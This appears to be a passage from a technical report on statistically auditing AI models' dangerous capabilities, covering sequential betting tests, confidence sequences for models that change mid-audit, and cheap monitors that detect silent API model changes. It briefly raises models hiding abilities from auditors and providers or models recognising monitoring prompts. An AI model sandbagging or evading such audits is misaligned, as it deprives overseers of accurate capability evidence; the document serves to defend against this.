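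An auditor can find evidence of the ability in very few queries. If she bets on a success rate of 10% against 1%, each success multiplies her wealth by 10 and each failure by 0.91, so two successes in the first 18 queries are enough to conclude that the rate is above 1%. A single success that she has checked by hand shows that the model can do the task at all, with no statistical test needed. Passing the model takes far more queries. A threshold of 85% accuracy needed 19 correct answers from query $m$ onwards, but a limit of 1% needs 299 failures. Those failures are also weak evidence if the model was hiding the ability, which a later section discusses.

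An attacker will choose the tasks that work, so a group's share of normal use is the wrong measure of whether it matters. If the hypothesis covers only groups with at least a 5% share and limits their success rate to 1%, it can be true of a model that always succeeds on one task in 2,000. The auditor can avoid this by listing the kinds of task she is worried about and setting the shares herself, so that each kind meets the minimum.

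Attackers can also try again. After 400 straight failures, an auditor's upper limit on the success rate of a single attempt is 0.75%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that this chance is at most 1%, the auditor would need 29,808 straight failures.

Splitting the task into milestones can reduce that number. Phuong and colleagues (2024) did this by starting each model from a prepared state at every milestone, and on one four-milestone task two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each milestone. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated that, at 97.5% confidence, forty failures at the complete task would leave a success chance of up to 8.8%. Forty failures divided equally among four milestones would leave, in the worst case, an 8.8% chance at each milestone,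 and these multiply to about 1 in 16,600 for the complete task.

Based on the record, an attacker can make up to 185 attempts before the risk reaches 1% if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, counting each try at one milestone as an attempt. If the model keeps the milestones it has passed, the limit is 10 attempts.

Multiplying the chances is valid only if the success chance at each milestone stays below its limit regardless of earlier events. If every milestone depends on one trick that the model can use in some campaigns but not others, the milestones succeed or fail together and the product is far too low. The model might also find a route that avoids a milestone, or reach one in a better position than the prepared state. The audit tests for none of these possibilities. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite work by Højmark and co-authors, who found that milestone estimates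 can understate success on the complete task.

Another approach is to extrapolate from test queries to deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures each test query's probability of eliciting a harmful output, even when that output never appears, and uses the highest probabilities to predict how often deployment queries will exceed a given probability. The forecasts were accurate for behaviours that had not occurred in testing, but they depend on an assumed shape for the extreme tail of the distribution. An alternative shape that moderately underestimated the extremes led to predicted frequencies that were much too low. The method also needs the model's output probabilities, so an auditor who sees only the answers can't use it.

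## What the guarantees say when the model changes during the audit

Most of the methods so far assume a fixed model, but a model can change during an audit. Its provider may update it, or it may remember earlier attempts and get better at the task. (The next section looks at evidence that served models change, and the one after at models and providers that respond to the audit on purpose.)

Let $\mu_t$ be the model's chance of success at query $t$, given everything that happened before it. If the evaluator draws programs at random with replacement, $\mu_t$ is the model's average success chance over the pool at query $t$, which stays constant for a fixed model. In this section, $\mu_t$ can change in any way from query to query and can depend on earlier answers.

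Suppose the model has an 80% chance of success on each of the first 200 queries and, after an update, a 40% chance on each of the next 100. The evaluator sees about 200 successes in 300 queries, or 67%. Whether her methods still work depends on whether she wants to claim that the success chance exceeded a limit at some query, that its average over the audit lies in a certain interval, or that the model now has a certain accuracy.

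### A limit on every query

The bets from the earlier sections can test the hypothesis that the chance never exceeded 20%, however the model changes. If she bets $\lambda_t \ge 0$ on success at query $t$, the expected factor for her wealth, given the past, is

$$1+\lambda_t(\mu_t-0.2)$$

This is at most 1 whenever $\mu_t$ is at most 0.2, and Ville's inequality requires only that this bound hold at each query. So if $\mu_t$ never exceeds 0.2, her wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, even if the model changes in response to her bets.

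A rejection shows that the model's chance of success was above 20% at some query up to that point, but not when, or whether it still is. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, distinguish a strong null hypothesis, which is about every step, from a weak one, which is about the average. They see little interest in rejecting the strong null when comparing forecasters, because hardly anyone believes that one forecaster beats another every time. Rejecting it matters more for a safety limit, because if a developer promises that the model's chance of success will stay below 20%, a single lapse breaks the promise.

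The evaluator can refute a promise that the model's chance of success stays within a limit at every query, but can't confirm it. A model with a 90% chance of success at one query and no chance at the other 399 has a 10% chance of failing all 400, so even 400 straight failures don't show that the limit held at every query.

A late change also makes the test slower. If the model succeeds 10% of the time for 200 queries and 50% of the time afterwards, the bet with factors 1.5 and 0.875 first shrinks the auditor's wealth to about a ten-millionth. She then needs roughly 139 more queries to reach 20, compared with 22 if she had started betting at the change. If she instead splits her wealth into 400 equal portions that start at different queries, as in the last section, the portion that starts just after the change reaches 20 on its own in about 66 queries.

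Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, apply the same reasoning to an audit that compares two groups of people. At each step the auditor sees the model's output for one person from each group, $y_t^0$ and $y_t^1$, both between 0 and 1. She multiplies her wealth by

$$1+\lambda_t(y_t^0-y_t^1)$$

and chooses $\lambda_t$, which can be positive or negative, from the earlier outputs. The hypothesis is that the two groups have equal expected outputs at every step. Both can rise or fall, because of retraining or a changing population, as long as they do so together.

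If a gap opens at step $n$ and never again falls below some size $\Delta$, Chugg and colleagues prove that the expected number of steps to a rejection is at most about

$$n + \frac{1}{\Delta^2}\log\frac{1}{\Delta^2\alpha}$$

with a constant factor on the second term. Halving the gap therefore multiplies the wait after the change by slightly more than four. If the gap closes again, the test may never reject, although it will if the gap lasts long enough.

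One experiment used a fair model on US census data for 400 steps and then switched to an unfair one. It compared the betting test with permutation tests, which measure how unusual the observed gap would be if the data were shuffled between the groups. The betting test kept its false-positive rate within the allowed level, but the permutation tests sometimes had rates above 10%, the highest level the experiment allowed, even with a correction for repeated testing. Shuffling assumes that the order of the data carries no information, and a change of model breaks that assumption.

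The test here can reject even if the model was fair on average. If the model favoured one group on odd steps and the other on even steps by the same amount, the average gap would be zero after every even step, but a bettor who switched sides at each step would still accumulate a lot of wealth.

### The average over the audit

The average success chance over the queries sent so far is called the running average:

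$$\tilde\mu_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mu_i$$

If every score lies between 0 and 1 and the auditor fixes $\rho > 0$ beforehand, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$ the normal-mixture interval, with its formula unchanged, contains $\tilde\mu_t$ at every query $t$ simultaneously. This follows from the general theory of Howard and colleagues, and the scores don't have to be independent or have the same mean. The earlier derivation still works because Hoeffding's lemma applies to each answer with its own mean $\mu_i$ in place of $m$, and the differences $x_i-\mu_i$ add up to $t(\bar s_t-\tilde\mu_t)$.

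With $\rho$ set for 400 queries, the interval in the example runs from 69.1% to 90.9% at query 200 and from 57.9% to 75.4% at query 300. Both intervals contain the running average, which is 80% at query 200 and 66.7% at query 300. But the second interval is well above the model's current success rate of 40%.

Her stopping rule now affects what she estimates. She reports an average of about 80% if she stops at query 200 and about 67% if she stops at query 300. Neither result is a statistical error, but a developer who could choose the stopping point would prefer one to the other. The auditor should therefore report which queries the average covers and when she sent them.

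Running averages are useful when the rate may not be constant. Choe and Ramdas compared probabilities from the website FiveThirtyEight with those from Las Vegas betting odds for 25,165 baseball games between 2010 and 2019. After about 10,000 games, the 95% confidence sequence for the average difference in accuracy favoured the betting odds for most of the remaining games. They didn't have to assume that either source was equally accurate in every season.

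However, the average responds slowly to change. In *Nonparametric extensions of randomized response for private confidence sets*, Waudby-Smith, Wu and Ramdas (2023) present a method for data with added privacy noise. The same interval, in different notation and assuming independent scores, is a special case of that method. They also simulated an experiment in which the difference between two treatments slowly changed sign. The running average became positive at observation 618, but the lower end of their confidence sequence became positive only at observation 1,654. The privacy noise accounts for part of that delay.

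The asymptotic sequence that Waudby-Smith and colleagues developed for continuous monitoring also has a version for running averages, which allows the scores to depend on earlier ones. It has three conditions:

- The variances of the individual scores, added up over the audit, must grow without limit. This fails if the model reaches a point where it always succeeds or always fails.
- Extreme scores must be rare enough. This is automatic for scores between 0 and 1 if the variances keep adding up.
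- The auditor's estimate of the average variance must become accurate.

When the success chance changes, the usual variance estimate breaks the last condition, but it is too large, which is the safe direction. In the example, the average variance of a single answer is 0.187, while the variance of all 300 scores together is 0.222 because it includes the difference between 80% and 40%. This makes the interval about 9% wider than necessary.

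### Why adaptive bets can miss the average

An auditor who changes her bets during the audit can reject a true hypothesis about the running average. Suppose the success chance alternates between 0 and 40%, starting with 0. The running average is never above 20%. She notices the pattern, bets nothing on the weak rounds, and uses the factors 1.5 and 0.875 on the strong ones. On each strong round, the logarithm of her wealth grows on average by

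$$0.4\log 1.5+0.6\log 0.875 = 0.082$$

The auditor needs $\log 20 \approx 3.0$, which takes about 36.5 strong rounds, or 73 queries. If she concludes that the running average exceeded 20%, she is wrong, and she is almost certain to make this mistake if the audit lasts long enough.

If she uses the same bet $\lambda$ on every round, this doesn't happen. A weak round always multiplies her wealth by $1-0.2\lambda$, and a strong round multiplies it by $1+0.2\lambda$ on average. Over each pair of rounds, the expected factor is

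$$(1-0.2\lambda)(1+0.2\lambda) = 1-0.04\lambda^2$$

which is below 1. What she gains on strong rounds no longer makes up for what she loses on weak ones.

The same calculation works for any pattern of change. Write $m$ for the limit, here 0.2. Since $1+y\le e^y$ for every number $y$, the expected factor at query $i$ is at most $\exp(\lambda_i(\mu_i-m))$. Dividing her wealth $W_t$ by all of these bounds gives

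$$M_t = W_t\,\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{t}\lambda_i(\mu_i-m)\right)$$

$M_t$ is again the wealth from a game that is fair at best, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If $W_t$ reaches 20 while the sum is zero or negative, $M_t$ must have reached 20 too. So, with 95% confidence, the sum is positive whenever $W_t$ is at least 20, which means that the average of the success chances, weighted by the size of her bets, is above $m$.

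With constant bets, the weighted average is the running average. In the alternating example, all the weight falls on the strong rounds, so the weighted average is 40%. Her rejection was correct for that average, and she was also right to reject the hypothesis that the chance never exceeded 20%.

*A lower confidence sequence for the changing mean of non-negative right heavy-tailed observations* (Mineiro, 2022) uses a more general form of $M_t$ with constant bets to get a lower bound on the running average. Mineiro points out that when the mean changes, the usual betting intervals cover only a weighted mixture of the means, with weights that depend on the data, and he considers such coverage of limited use.

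Those intervals do allow other kinds of change. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) requires only that the expected score, given the past, is the same at every query. In one of its simulations, the mean was 0.5 throughout, but the variance rose from about 0.012 to 0.25 after the first several hundred or several thousand scores. The intervals remained tight after the switch, though they seemed to shrink more slowly. So the intervals stay valid if an update makes a model's partial-credit scores more variable without changing their average.

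A mixture of constant bets also works if the auditor uses the same mixture for every candidate average, as the normal mixture does. The evenly spread bets use a different mixture for each candidate, so the argument above doesn't show that their interval follows the running average as it changes. She can still use these bets to test whether the running average ever exceeded a limit, by betting only on rates above that limit.

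An auditor can still use an interval whose width adapts to the data. The empirical-Bernstein sequence of Howard and colleagues compares each score with a prediction made before the score was seen, and it narrows when the predictions are good. The predictions can use trends or a machine-learning model, and the interval covers the running average even if the predictions are poor.

### When the intervals stop overlapping

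An auditor can safely report the overlap of all the intervals so far only if the model stays fixed. If the model changes, each interval estimates a different running average, and the overlap can exclude all of those averages.

At query 300 in the example, the overlap runs from 69.1% to 75.4%, which already excludes the running average of 66.7%. The table shows what happens if she continues and the model's success rate stays at 40%, assuming that successes arrive at exactly that rate.

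| Query | Running average | Interval at that query | Overlap of all intervals so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80.0% | 69.1% to 90.9% | 69.1% to 90.9% |
| 300 | 66.7% | 57.9% to 75.4% | 69.1% to 75.4% |
| 370 | 61.6% | 53.7% to 69.5% | 69.1% to 69.5% |
| 376 | 61.3% | 53.5% to 69.1% | none |

The overlap is most misleading just before it disappears. At query 370 it is only 0.4 points wide, and an auditor who stops when the overlap is narrow enough would stop there and report about 69%, even though the model's current success rate is 40%.

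An empty overlap is evidence that the expected score changed. If the score had been the same at every query, all the intervals would contain it with probability at least 95%, so the overlap would be empty at most 5% of the time. The model may not be the cause, since moving from easy programs to hard ones during the audit would have the same effect. A nonempty overlap is only weak evidence that nothing changed. In the example, the overlap became empty only 176 queries after the change. When the model may be changing, the auditor should report the latest interval on its own and use the overlap only as a warning.

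### Which assumption breaks in each method

**Tests between two rates.** Wald's test uses a constant bet, so part of its guarantee still holds. With an upper boundary of 20, a verdict of "above" means that the running average was above 20% at the time of the verdict. With a lower boundary of 1/20, "below" means that it was under 30%. Neither verdict describes the model after a later update, and the expected numbers of queries no longer apply.

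Drawing without replacement saves queries because a fixed model can crack a fixed number of programs in the pool. Suppose the model cracks 160 of the first 200 programs in a pool of 400, and then an update reduces its success rate to 40%. It cracks about 80 of the remaining 200, and the interval ends as a single point at 60%. That is the correct score for this pass through the pool, but neither version of the model would score 60% on the whole pool. The confidence sequence had already excluded 60% by query 200, so its earlier and final intervals contradict each other. Hsu and Shekhar set the odds using item-by-item success chances, which have the same weakness.

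Putting the items in random order, as the optstop package requires, makes early and late items equally difficult on average, but it doesn't make answers from different versions of a model exchangeable. If a model has an 80% chance of success on five tries at an item and a 40% chance on the next five, the package treats them as ten tries with a single chance near 60%. The credible interval keeps narrowing, and the package doesn't warn the auditor that the success rate has changed.

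An adaptive test assumes that a model's ability stays constant. Suppose a model answers 20 items with an ability of 1 and then 20 more with an ability of 0, and the items have a discrimination of 1.5. The estimate ends at about 0.5, with a reported standard error of about 0.2. The raw score hides much of the change because the test selects easier items as the estimate falls. An auditor would be more likely to notice the change in a plot of item difficulty over time. She could still test whether the ability ever exceeded a limit by betting on success at each item, with odds based on that limit. This method requires correct item curves but not a constant ability.

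After the model is updated, the pool estimate in *CELEUS* still includes scores collected before the update. If the model's average score falls from 80% to 40% after 200 queries in a pool of 400 items, the target of each later estimate is 60%. In a pool of 68,221 items, the same 200 answers raise the target only to 40.1%. But the confidence sequence also uses the first 200 estimates, whose target was 80%.

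The simpler weighted estimate $\phi$ handles a changing model better. At each query, its expected value is the model's current accuracy on the whole pool, whatever happened before. The plain average of the $\phi$ values therefore estimates the model's average accuracy so far, even if the auditor favours some items early and others later. Howard and colleagues use the same weighting in medical-style experiments to estimate the average treatment effect among the people treated so far. They combine it with the empirical-Bernstein sequence, which allows for the wider range of weighted scores.

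Small selection probabilities can produce very large values of $\phi$, which can still loosen some confidence bounds. In Mineiro's simulation, a single large weight after about 100 observations visibly lowered the empirical-Bernstein bound but didn't affect his own. His bound requires nonnegative scores, so an auditor would have to apply it to weighted scores without the prediction term.

After 299 straight failures, the evaluator can exclude an average success chance of 1% or more, even if the model changed during the audit. For a given average, the probability that every attempt fails is highest when every attempt has the same chance of success, so the calculation for a fixed model is the worst case. But the current success rate can be high while the average is low. A model with no chance of success for 250 queries and a 5% chance on each of the next 49 has an 8% probability of failing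 all 299.

If the model changes during the audit, Zhou and colleagues' search for weak subgroups keeps its false-alarm guarantee because it tests a claim about every query. Li, Hays and colleagues' upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure is no longer guaranteed, because an update can raise that chance.

### What the model can do now

Readers of an audit usually want to know how capable the model is today. If the model can change without limit, no interval can be both guaranteed to hold and narrow enough to be useful. The interval for the next query is computed from past answers, and the model could switch to any success probability between 0 and 1 just before that query without altering those answers. An interval that is right 95% of the time in every case must therefore include each possible value with at least 95% probability, which makes its average width at least 95 percentage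 points.

With a limit on how fast the model changes, the evaluator can use only her most recent answers. Suppose the success chance moves by at most $d$ per query, and she averages the last $w$ answers. These are about $w/2$ queries old on average, so the change in the model can bias her estimate by up to about $dw/2$. For scores of 0 and 1, the 95% sampling error is at most $0.98/\sqrt w$. The total error is therefore at most about

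$$\frac{0.98}{\sqrt w}+\frac{dw}{2}$$

A longer window reduces the sampling error but increases the bias. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best length:

$$w = \left(\frac{0.98}{d}\right)^{2/3}$$

For $d = 0.0005$, or one percentage point every 20 queries, this is about 157 queries.

| Answers in the window | Sampling error | Largest bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15.5 points | 1.0 | 16.5 |
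| 100 | 9.8 | 2.5 | 12.3 |
| 157 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 11.7 |
| 400 | 4.9 | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 25.0 | 28.1 |

The auditor can't get the error below about ±12 points, and a larger budget won't help if she queries at the same rate. At the best window length, the total error is proportional to the cube root of $d$, so to halve the error, the model must change one-eighth as much per query.

If the model changes with time and not with the number of queries, an auditor may be able to reduce the change between queries by sending them faster. A drift of five points a day is 0.05 points per query at 100 queries a day, but only about 0.006 points at 800 queries a day. At the faster rate, the best window is about 630 queries, and the total error is about ±6 points. When a provider might change the model gradually, running the audit in a short burst is therefore better than spreading it over weeks.

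The error of ±12 points applies if she checks the estimate once, at a query number she chose beforehand. If she plans ten checks, she could allow each one an error rate of 0.5% instead of 5%. The best window then grows to about 199 queries, and the total error to about ±15 points. Checking after every query would need an even wider interval.

A sudden change breaks the limit on drift. In the original example, a window of 157 answers at query 300 contains 57 from before the update and 100 from after it. Its average is about 55%, and the interval of ±11.7 points excludes the true rate of 40%. If the provider announces the date of the update, the evaluator should discard all earlier answers. The 100 later answers give an ordinary interval of 40% ± 9.6 points. If she picks the date by looking for a drop in the scores, the ordinary interval isn't valid, because she has selected answers by their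 results.

The table summarizes which claims she can support under each kind of change.

| Claim | Fixed model | One sudden change | Drift with a known limit | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chance exceeded 20% at some query | Any bets on success | Any bets on success | Any bets on success | Any bets on success |
| The running average is in this interval | Any confidence sequence | Normal mixture | Normal mixture | Normal mixture |
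| The overlap of all intervals contains the accuracy | Yes | No | No | No |
| The model now has this accuracy | Any confidence sequence | Only with answers from after a known date | Recent window, with an allowance for drift | No |

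## Detecting that the model has changed, and re-auditing it

If a model can change without limit, an evaluator can't conclude anything certain about what it can do today from its past answers. She therefore needs to know whether the model has changed since she tested it, but providers often don't tell her.

### How often served models change

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the same one-letter prompt every hour to 189 endpoints (each one model served by one provider) for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Observation time across all endpoints totaled 42.8 years, so the average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a four-week audit has about a 6% chance of spanning a change, and an endpoint has a 58% chance of changing at least once in a year.

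The rate of suspected changes varied a lot between providers. Fireworks had nine in 4.1 endpoint-years, and OpenAI had none in 6.9. By the rule of three, OpenAI's record is still compatible with up to 0.43 changes per endpoint-year. No provider confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes. Two of the providers contacted did not reply, and two declined to share details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

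Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, distinguishes two kinds of change. In *version drift*, the provider keeps the name and the underlying model but changes how it serves the model, for example by changing the hardware, safety filters or default settings. In *product drift*, the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name.

Facchini ran the same bias audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls in total. Each model played a venture investor and decided how much money to give a startup whose founder's name and university varied. Within a year, providers had retired two of the four models from the first round and withdrawn a third from the access route used for the audit. Only a date-stamped version of GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name.

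GPT-4.1 gave more money to founders from elite universities in both years, but the gap shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. A joint test of nine measured effects gave p = 0.005, which is good evidence that the overall pattern changed. The evidence that the university gap itself changed is much weaker. When Facchini treated the 36 founder names as the units of analysis, none of the nine changes was significant after correction for multiple testing. The prompts were identical in both years, so they can't explain the difference, but the answers aren't enough to tell whether the cause was version drift or a silent replacement.

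### Restarting the evidence at every possible change

Suppose the model has long cracked 20% of programs, and the evaluator wants an alarm if its success rate rises to 50%. She can use the earlier bet, which multiplies her wealth by 2.5 after a success and by 0.625 after a failure. But as in the last section, she loses money until the change happens.

Splitting her starting wealth among many starting dates is less useful in a watch that lasts for years, because the portions for later dates become very small. The classical alternative is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It resets her wealth to 1 before the next bet whenever it has fallen below 1:

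$$C_t = \max(C_{t-1},\,1)\times L_t$$

Here $L_t$ is 2.5 or 0.625, depending on the answer. $C_t$ is the most wealth she could have now if she had started betting at any one of the queries so far. The table shows a run in which the model starts to do better at the seventh answer.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success? | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
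| One bet from the start | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 1.49 | 0.93 | 2.33 | 5.82 | 14.6 |
| CUSUM | 0.63 | 0.63 | 2.50 | 1.56 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 2.50 | 6.25 | 3.91 | 9.77 | 24.4 | 61.0 |

Resetting her wealth amounts to adding free money, so Ville's inequality no longer applies and the threshold of 20 loses its meaning. The guarantee is now about how often false alarms occur. To derive it, suppose she adds a fresh unit of money before every query and bets everything she has. This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, with total

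$$R_t = (R_{t-1}+1)\times L_t$$

If the model hasn't changed, every bet is fair, so the bettor's expected total equals the amount she has put in, which is one unit per query. When she raises a false alarm at threshold $A$, she holds at least $A$, so on average she must have put in at least $A$. The average wait for a false alarm is therefore at least $A$ queries. CUSUM satisfies the same bound because the largest of several amounts is never more than their sum.

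After the model changes, the logarithm of the auditor's wealth grows by $D$ per query on average, so the alarm sounds after about $\log A / D$ queries.

| Average wait for a false alarm, at least | Delay if the rate rises from 20% to 50% | Delay if it rises from 20% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 queries | 21 | 163 |
| 1,000 | 31 | 245 |
| 10,000 | 41 | 327 |
| 100,000 | 52 | 409 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer requires only 10 extra queries to detect the large rise and 82 to detect the small one. But this calculation assumes she knows the old rate exactly. If the old rate was really 25%, the chart set to detect 30% has almost no tendency to fall back, and at the highest threshold it will raise a false alarm about every 2,000 queries instead of every 100,000.

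### Watching the answers

An auditor can watch for changes in the model's scores. Richter and co-authors presented a behavioural-shift test for this at ICLR 2025. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes it as an anytime-valid test based on an e-process.

A simple test of this kind for the exploit audit pairs each new score with a stored score from the original audit and multiplies the evaluator's wealth by $1+\lambda(x_{\text{old}}-x_{\text{new}})$. Chugg and colleagues used this bet to compare two groups of people. With the best choice of $\lambda$, wealth reaches 20 after about 76 pairs if the success rate has dropped from 60% to 40%, and after about 1,190 if it has dropped from 57.5% to 52.5%. At $200 an attempt, 1,190 new attempts would cost $238,000, which rules out frequent checks for small changes.

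### Watching the probabilities

The hourly survey was so cheap because it never measured a capability. Before a model writes a token (a word or part of a word), it calculates a probability for every token it could write next. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities. They fluctuate a little even between identical requests, because providers process requests in changing batches and on different machines, so the method compares averages. With $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ as the average log probability of token $i$ in an earlier and a later sample, the statistic is

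$$S = \frac{1}{n_{\text{tok}}}\sum_{i=1}^{n_{\text{tok}}}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where $n_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of different tokens seen. A permutation test, which shuffles the two samples together, turns $S$ into a p-value.

Chauvin and colleagues tested log-probability tracking on TinyChange, a set of 58 small modifications that they applied to each of five open models. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher value of the statistic than an unchanged one. Log-probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915 and cost $0.14 a year for hourly checks. A test on 100 algebra questions had an AUC of 0.878 and cost $332 a year, and MET, which compares the text of longer answers, had an AUC of 0.670 and cost $146 a year. When the modification deleted some of the model's weights, log-probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 with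 only one weight in 1,024 missing. To reach the same AUC, the algebra test needed one weight in 16 to be missing, and MET needed one in two.

These figures don't apply directly to the survey, which used a much stricter rule. Its 42.8 endpoint-years contain about 375,000 hourly checks, and a 5% test at each would have raised nearly 19,000 false alarms. The rule therefore compared the last 24 hours with the 24 hours before, and flagged a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Nobody knows the rule's false-alarm rate, or how many changes it missed, because the researchers had no record of when models changed. The rule will also tend to miss gradual changes, since each day looks much like the day before.

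A CUSUM chart, which the paper mentions only as an option, could detect changes sooner from the same data. Suppose a change has an AUC of 0.9 and the statistic is normally distributed with the same spread before and after. With hourly checks and a threshold strict enough for one false alarm a year, each check would have only a 3% chance of catching this change. CUSUM adds up the evidence from successive checks and, if they are independent, would catch it after about six hours with no more false alarms.

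### Watching inputs that are nearly tied

Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that detects changes using only the text of the answers.

It relies on the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it picks the next token. If two tokens have internal scores $z_1$ and $z_2$, the odds between them at temperature $T$ are $e^{(z_1-z_2)/T}$. If the scores are tied and $T = 0.01$, each token appears half the time. An update that moves one score by 0.05 changes the odds to 148 to 1, so one token rarely appears. If one token had started a full point ahead, the same update would have had no visible effect.

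Rounding and fluctuations between requests make exact ties common in practice, although in theory they should almost never happen. B3IT finds them by sending very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one output. Of 131 endpoints, 78% had at least one such prompt.

The simplest version of the test samples a tied prompt $n_1$ times at the start and $n_2$ times later. It raises an alarm if a token appears in one sample and not in the other. If nothing has changed and $k$ tokens are equally likely, the false-alarm rate is at most

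$$k\left(1-\tfrac1k\right)^{n_1}+k\left(1-\tfrac1k\right)^{n_2}$$

With two evenly tied tokens, 50 early samples and three later ones, the false alarm rate is 25% per check, because three later samples will often agree by chance. Fifteen later samples reduce that to about one false alarm in two years of hourly checks. But real ties are rarely perfect. If one token appears 80% of the time, all 15 later samples agree 3.5% of the time, which causes a false alarm roughly every 28 hours. Misses are much less of a problem when an update breaks an even tie, because the test then fails only if all 50 early samples showed the surviving token.

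In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues made the test more robust by averaging the differences over five prompts, with three later samples each. On an extended TinyChange benchmark, this version reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

They then checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, and counted a change only if the difference stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four days. Eight endpoints changed, which is equivalent to about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier survey. The later study chose mainly cheap endpoints, which may explain part of the higher rate. One of the eight changes matches a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

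### Partial replacement

A company that passes requests on to other providers might send only some of those requests to a cheaper model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin designed IRIS to detect this. It prompts the model for random digits or coin flips, because models are bad at producing random output and each is biased in its own way, and compares the answers with those from a trusted copy of the advertised model.

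The standard version fixes its number of queries in advance, but Zhang and colleagues also tried a betting version that can stop at any time. The advertised model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and something else supplied 30% of the answers. Each run had at most 200 queries.

| Source of 30% of the answers | Runs with an alarm | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Another size of the same model family | over 99% | 28 |
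| A distinct model | over 99% | 68 |
| The same model at another temperature | 0.95% | about 200 (no decision) |
| The advertised model (no replacement) | 0.45% | – |

When the other model supplied every answer, the averages fell to 8 and 17. Mixing in 70% genuine answers made detection take about four times as long. The distinct model took longer to detect than the close relative, so detection speed doesn't show how different the replacement's capabilities are.

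The very low sensitivity to temperature is intentional. Zhang and colleagues wanted to detect cheaper models, and a provider that charges by the token gains nothing from changing the temperature. A capability auditor may care about temperature, though, because it can affect how often an exploit works. Replaced answers can also be harder to detect when they come in bursts. In a simulation with 80 queries, bursts of about 16 lowered the detection rate from 100% to 77%.

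### What an alarm says about capability

An alarm from any of these monitors means that the outputs changed on a few artificial prompts. In one case from the hourly survey, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider made a superficial change to how it converts tokens into text. IRIS distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers that served the same open model, so moving an audit from one provider to another could also set off an alarm. Neither finding shows any difference in what the models can do.

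Silence is weak evidence as well. Suppose the provider adds a filter that blocks requests for exploits. The model's reply to the letter "x" stays exactly the same, while its success rate in the exploit audit drops to zero. All the methods tested on TinyChange also had trouble with LoRA, a popular way of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to a model's weights than ordinary fine-tuning. (Providers may also recognize the monitoring prompts and treat them differently, as the next section discusses.)

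An auditor can reduce these blind spots by adding a few prompts from the domain she cares about, such as the opening lines of an exploit task. She still needs scored attempts to learn whether the capability has changed.

### Dividing the budget between watching and measuring

The cheap monitors cost so little that an auditor with $80,000 for attempts should always run one. The main expense of monitoring is responding to alarms. If she checks each alarm with 50 fresh attempts, one false alarm costs $10,000. Under the same assumptions as in the CUSUM example, making false alarms a hundred times rarer delays detection by only about three hourly checks, so she should set a very high threshold.

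A monitor can also date the change without using the scores, so the ordinary interval for the later answers stays valid. She can discard the attempts made before that date, plus a day's worth to allow for the delay, and analyse the rest as usual.

She also has to decide how many attempts to hold back for a re-audit. If the model's success rate is around 50%, splitting 400 attempts evenly between the two audits gives the difference a standard error of 5.0 percentage points. The standard error rises to 5.8 points with 300 attempts first and 100 later, and to 8.3 with 360 and 40. But the even split widens the first audit's interval to ±6.9 points, from ±4.9 if she used all 400 attempts at once. That loss of precision is worth accepting if the result has to remain current for a year, but not if someone will make a single decision on it next week. If no alarm has come by the end of the year, she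 can use the reserved attempts to refine the original estimate.

### When two scores are too few to compare

Early results for new models often come from only a few attempts. The UK AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints (saved versions) of Claude Mythos Preview on the same cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. In results from April and May 2026, the earlier checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10.

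The success rate doubled, but chance could easily produce such a gap. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, the nine successes would be spread at random over the 20 attempts. The probability that the earlier checkpoint gets three or fewer is

$$\frac{\binom{10}{3}\binom{10}{6}+\binom{10}{2}\binom{10}{7}+\binom{10}{1}\binom{10}{8}+\binom{10}{0}\binom{10}{9}}{\binom{20}{9}} = 0.185$$

An equally large gap in the other direction has the same probability, so Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.37.

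This is not evidence that the checkpoints are equally capable either. A rough 95% interval for the improvement runs from −12 to +72 percentage points. Even if the true rates were exactly 30% and 60%, the exact test would find a significant difference only about one time in eight with ten attempts at each checkpoint. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 42 attempts at each.

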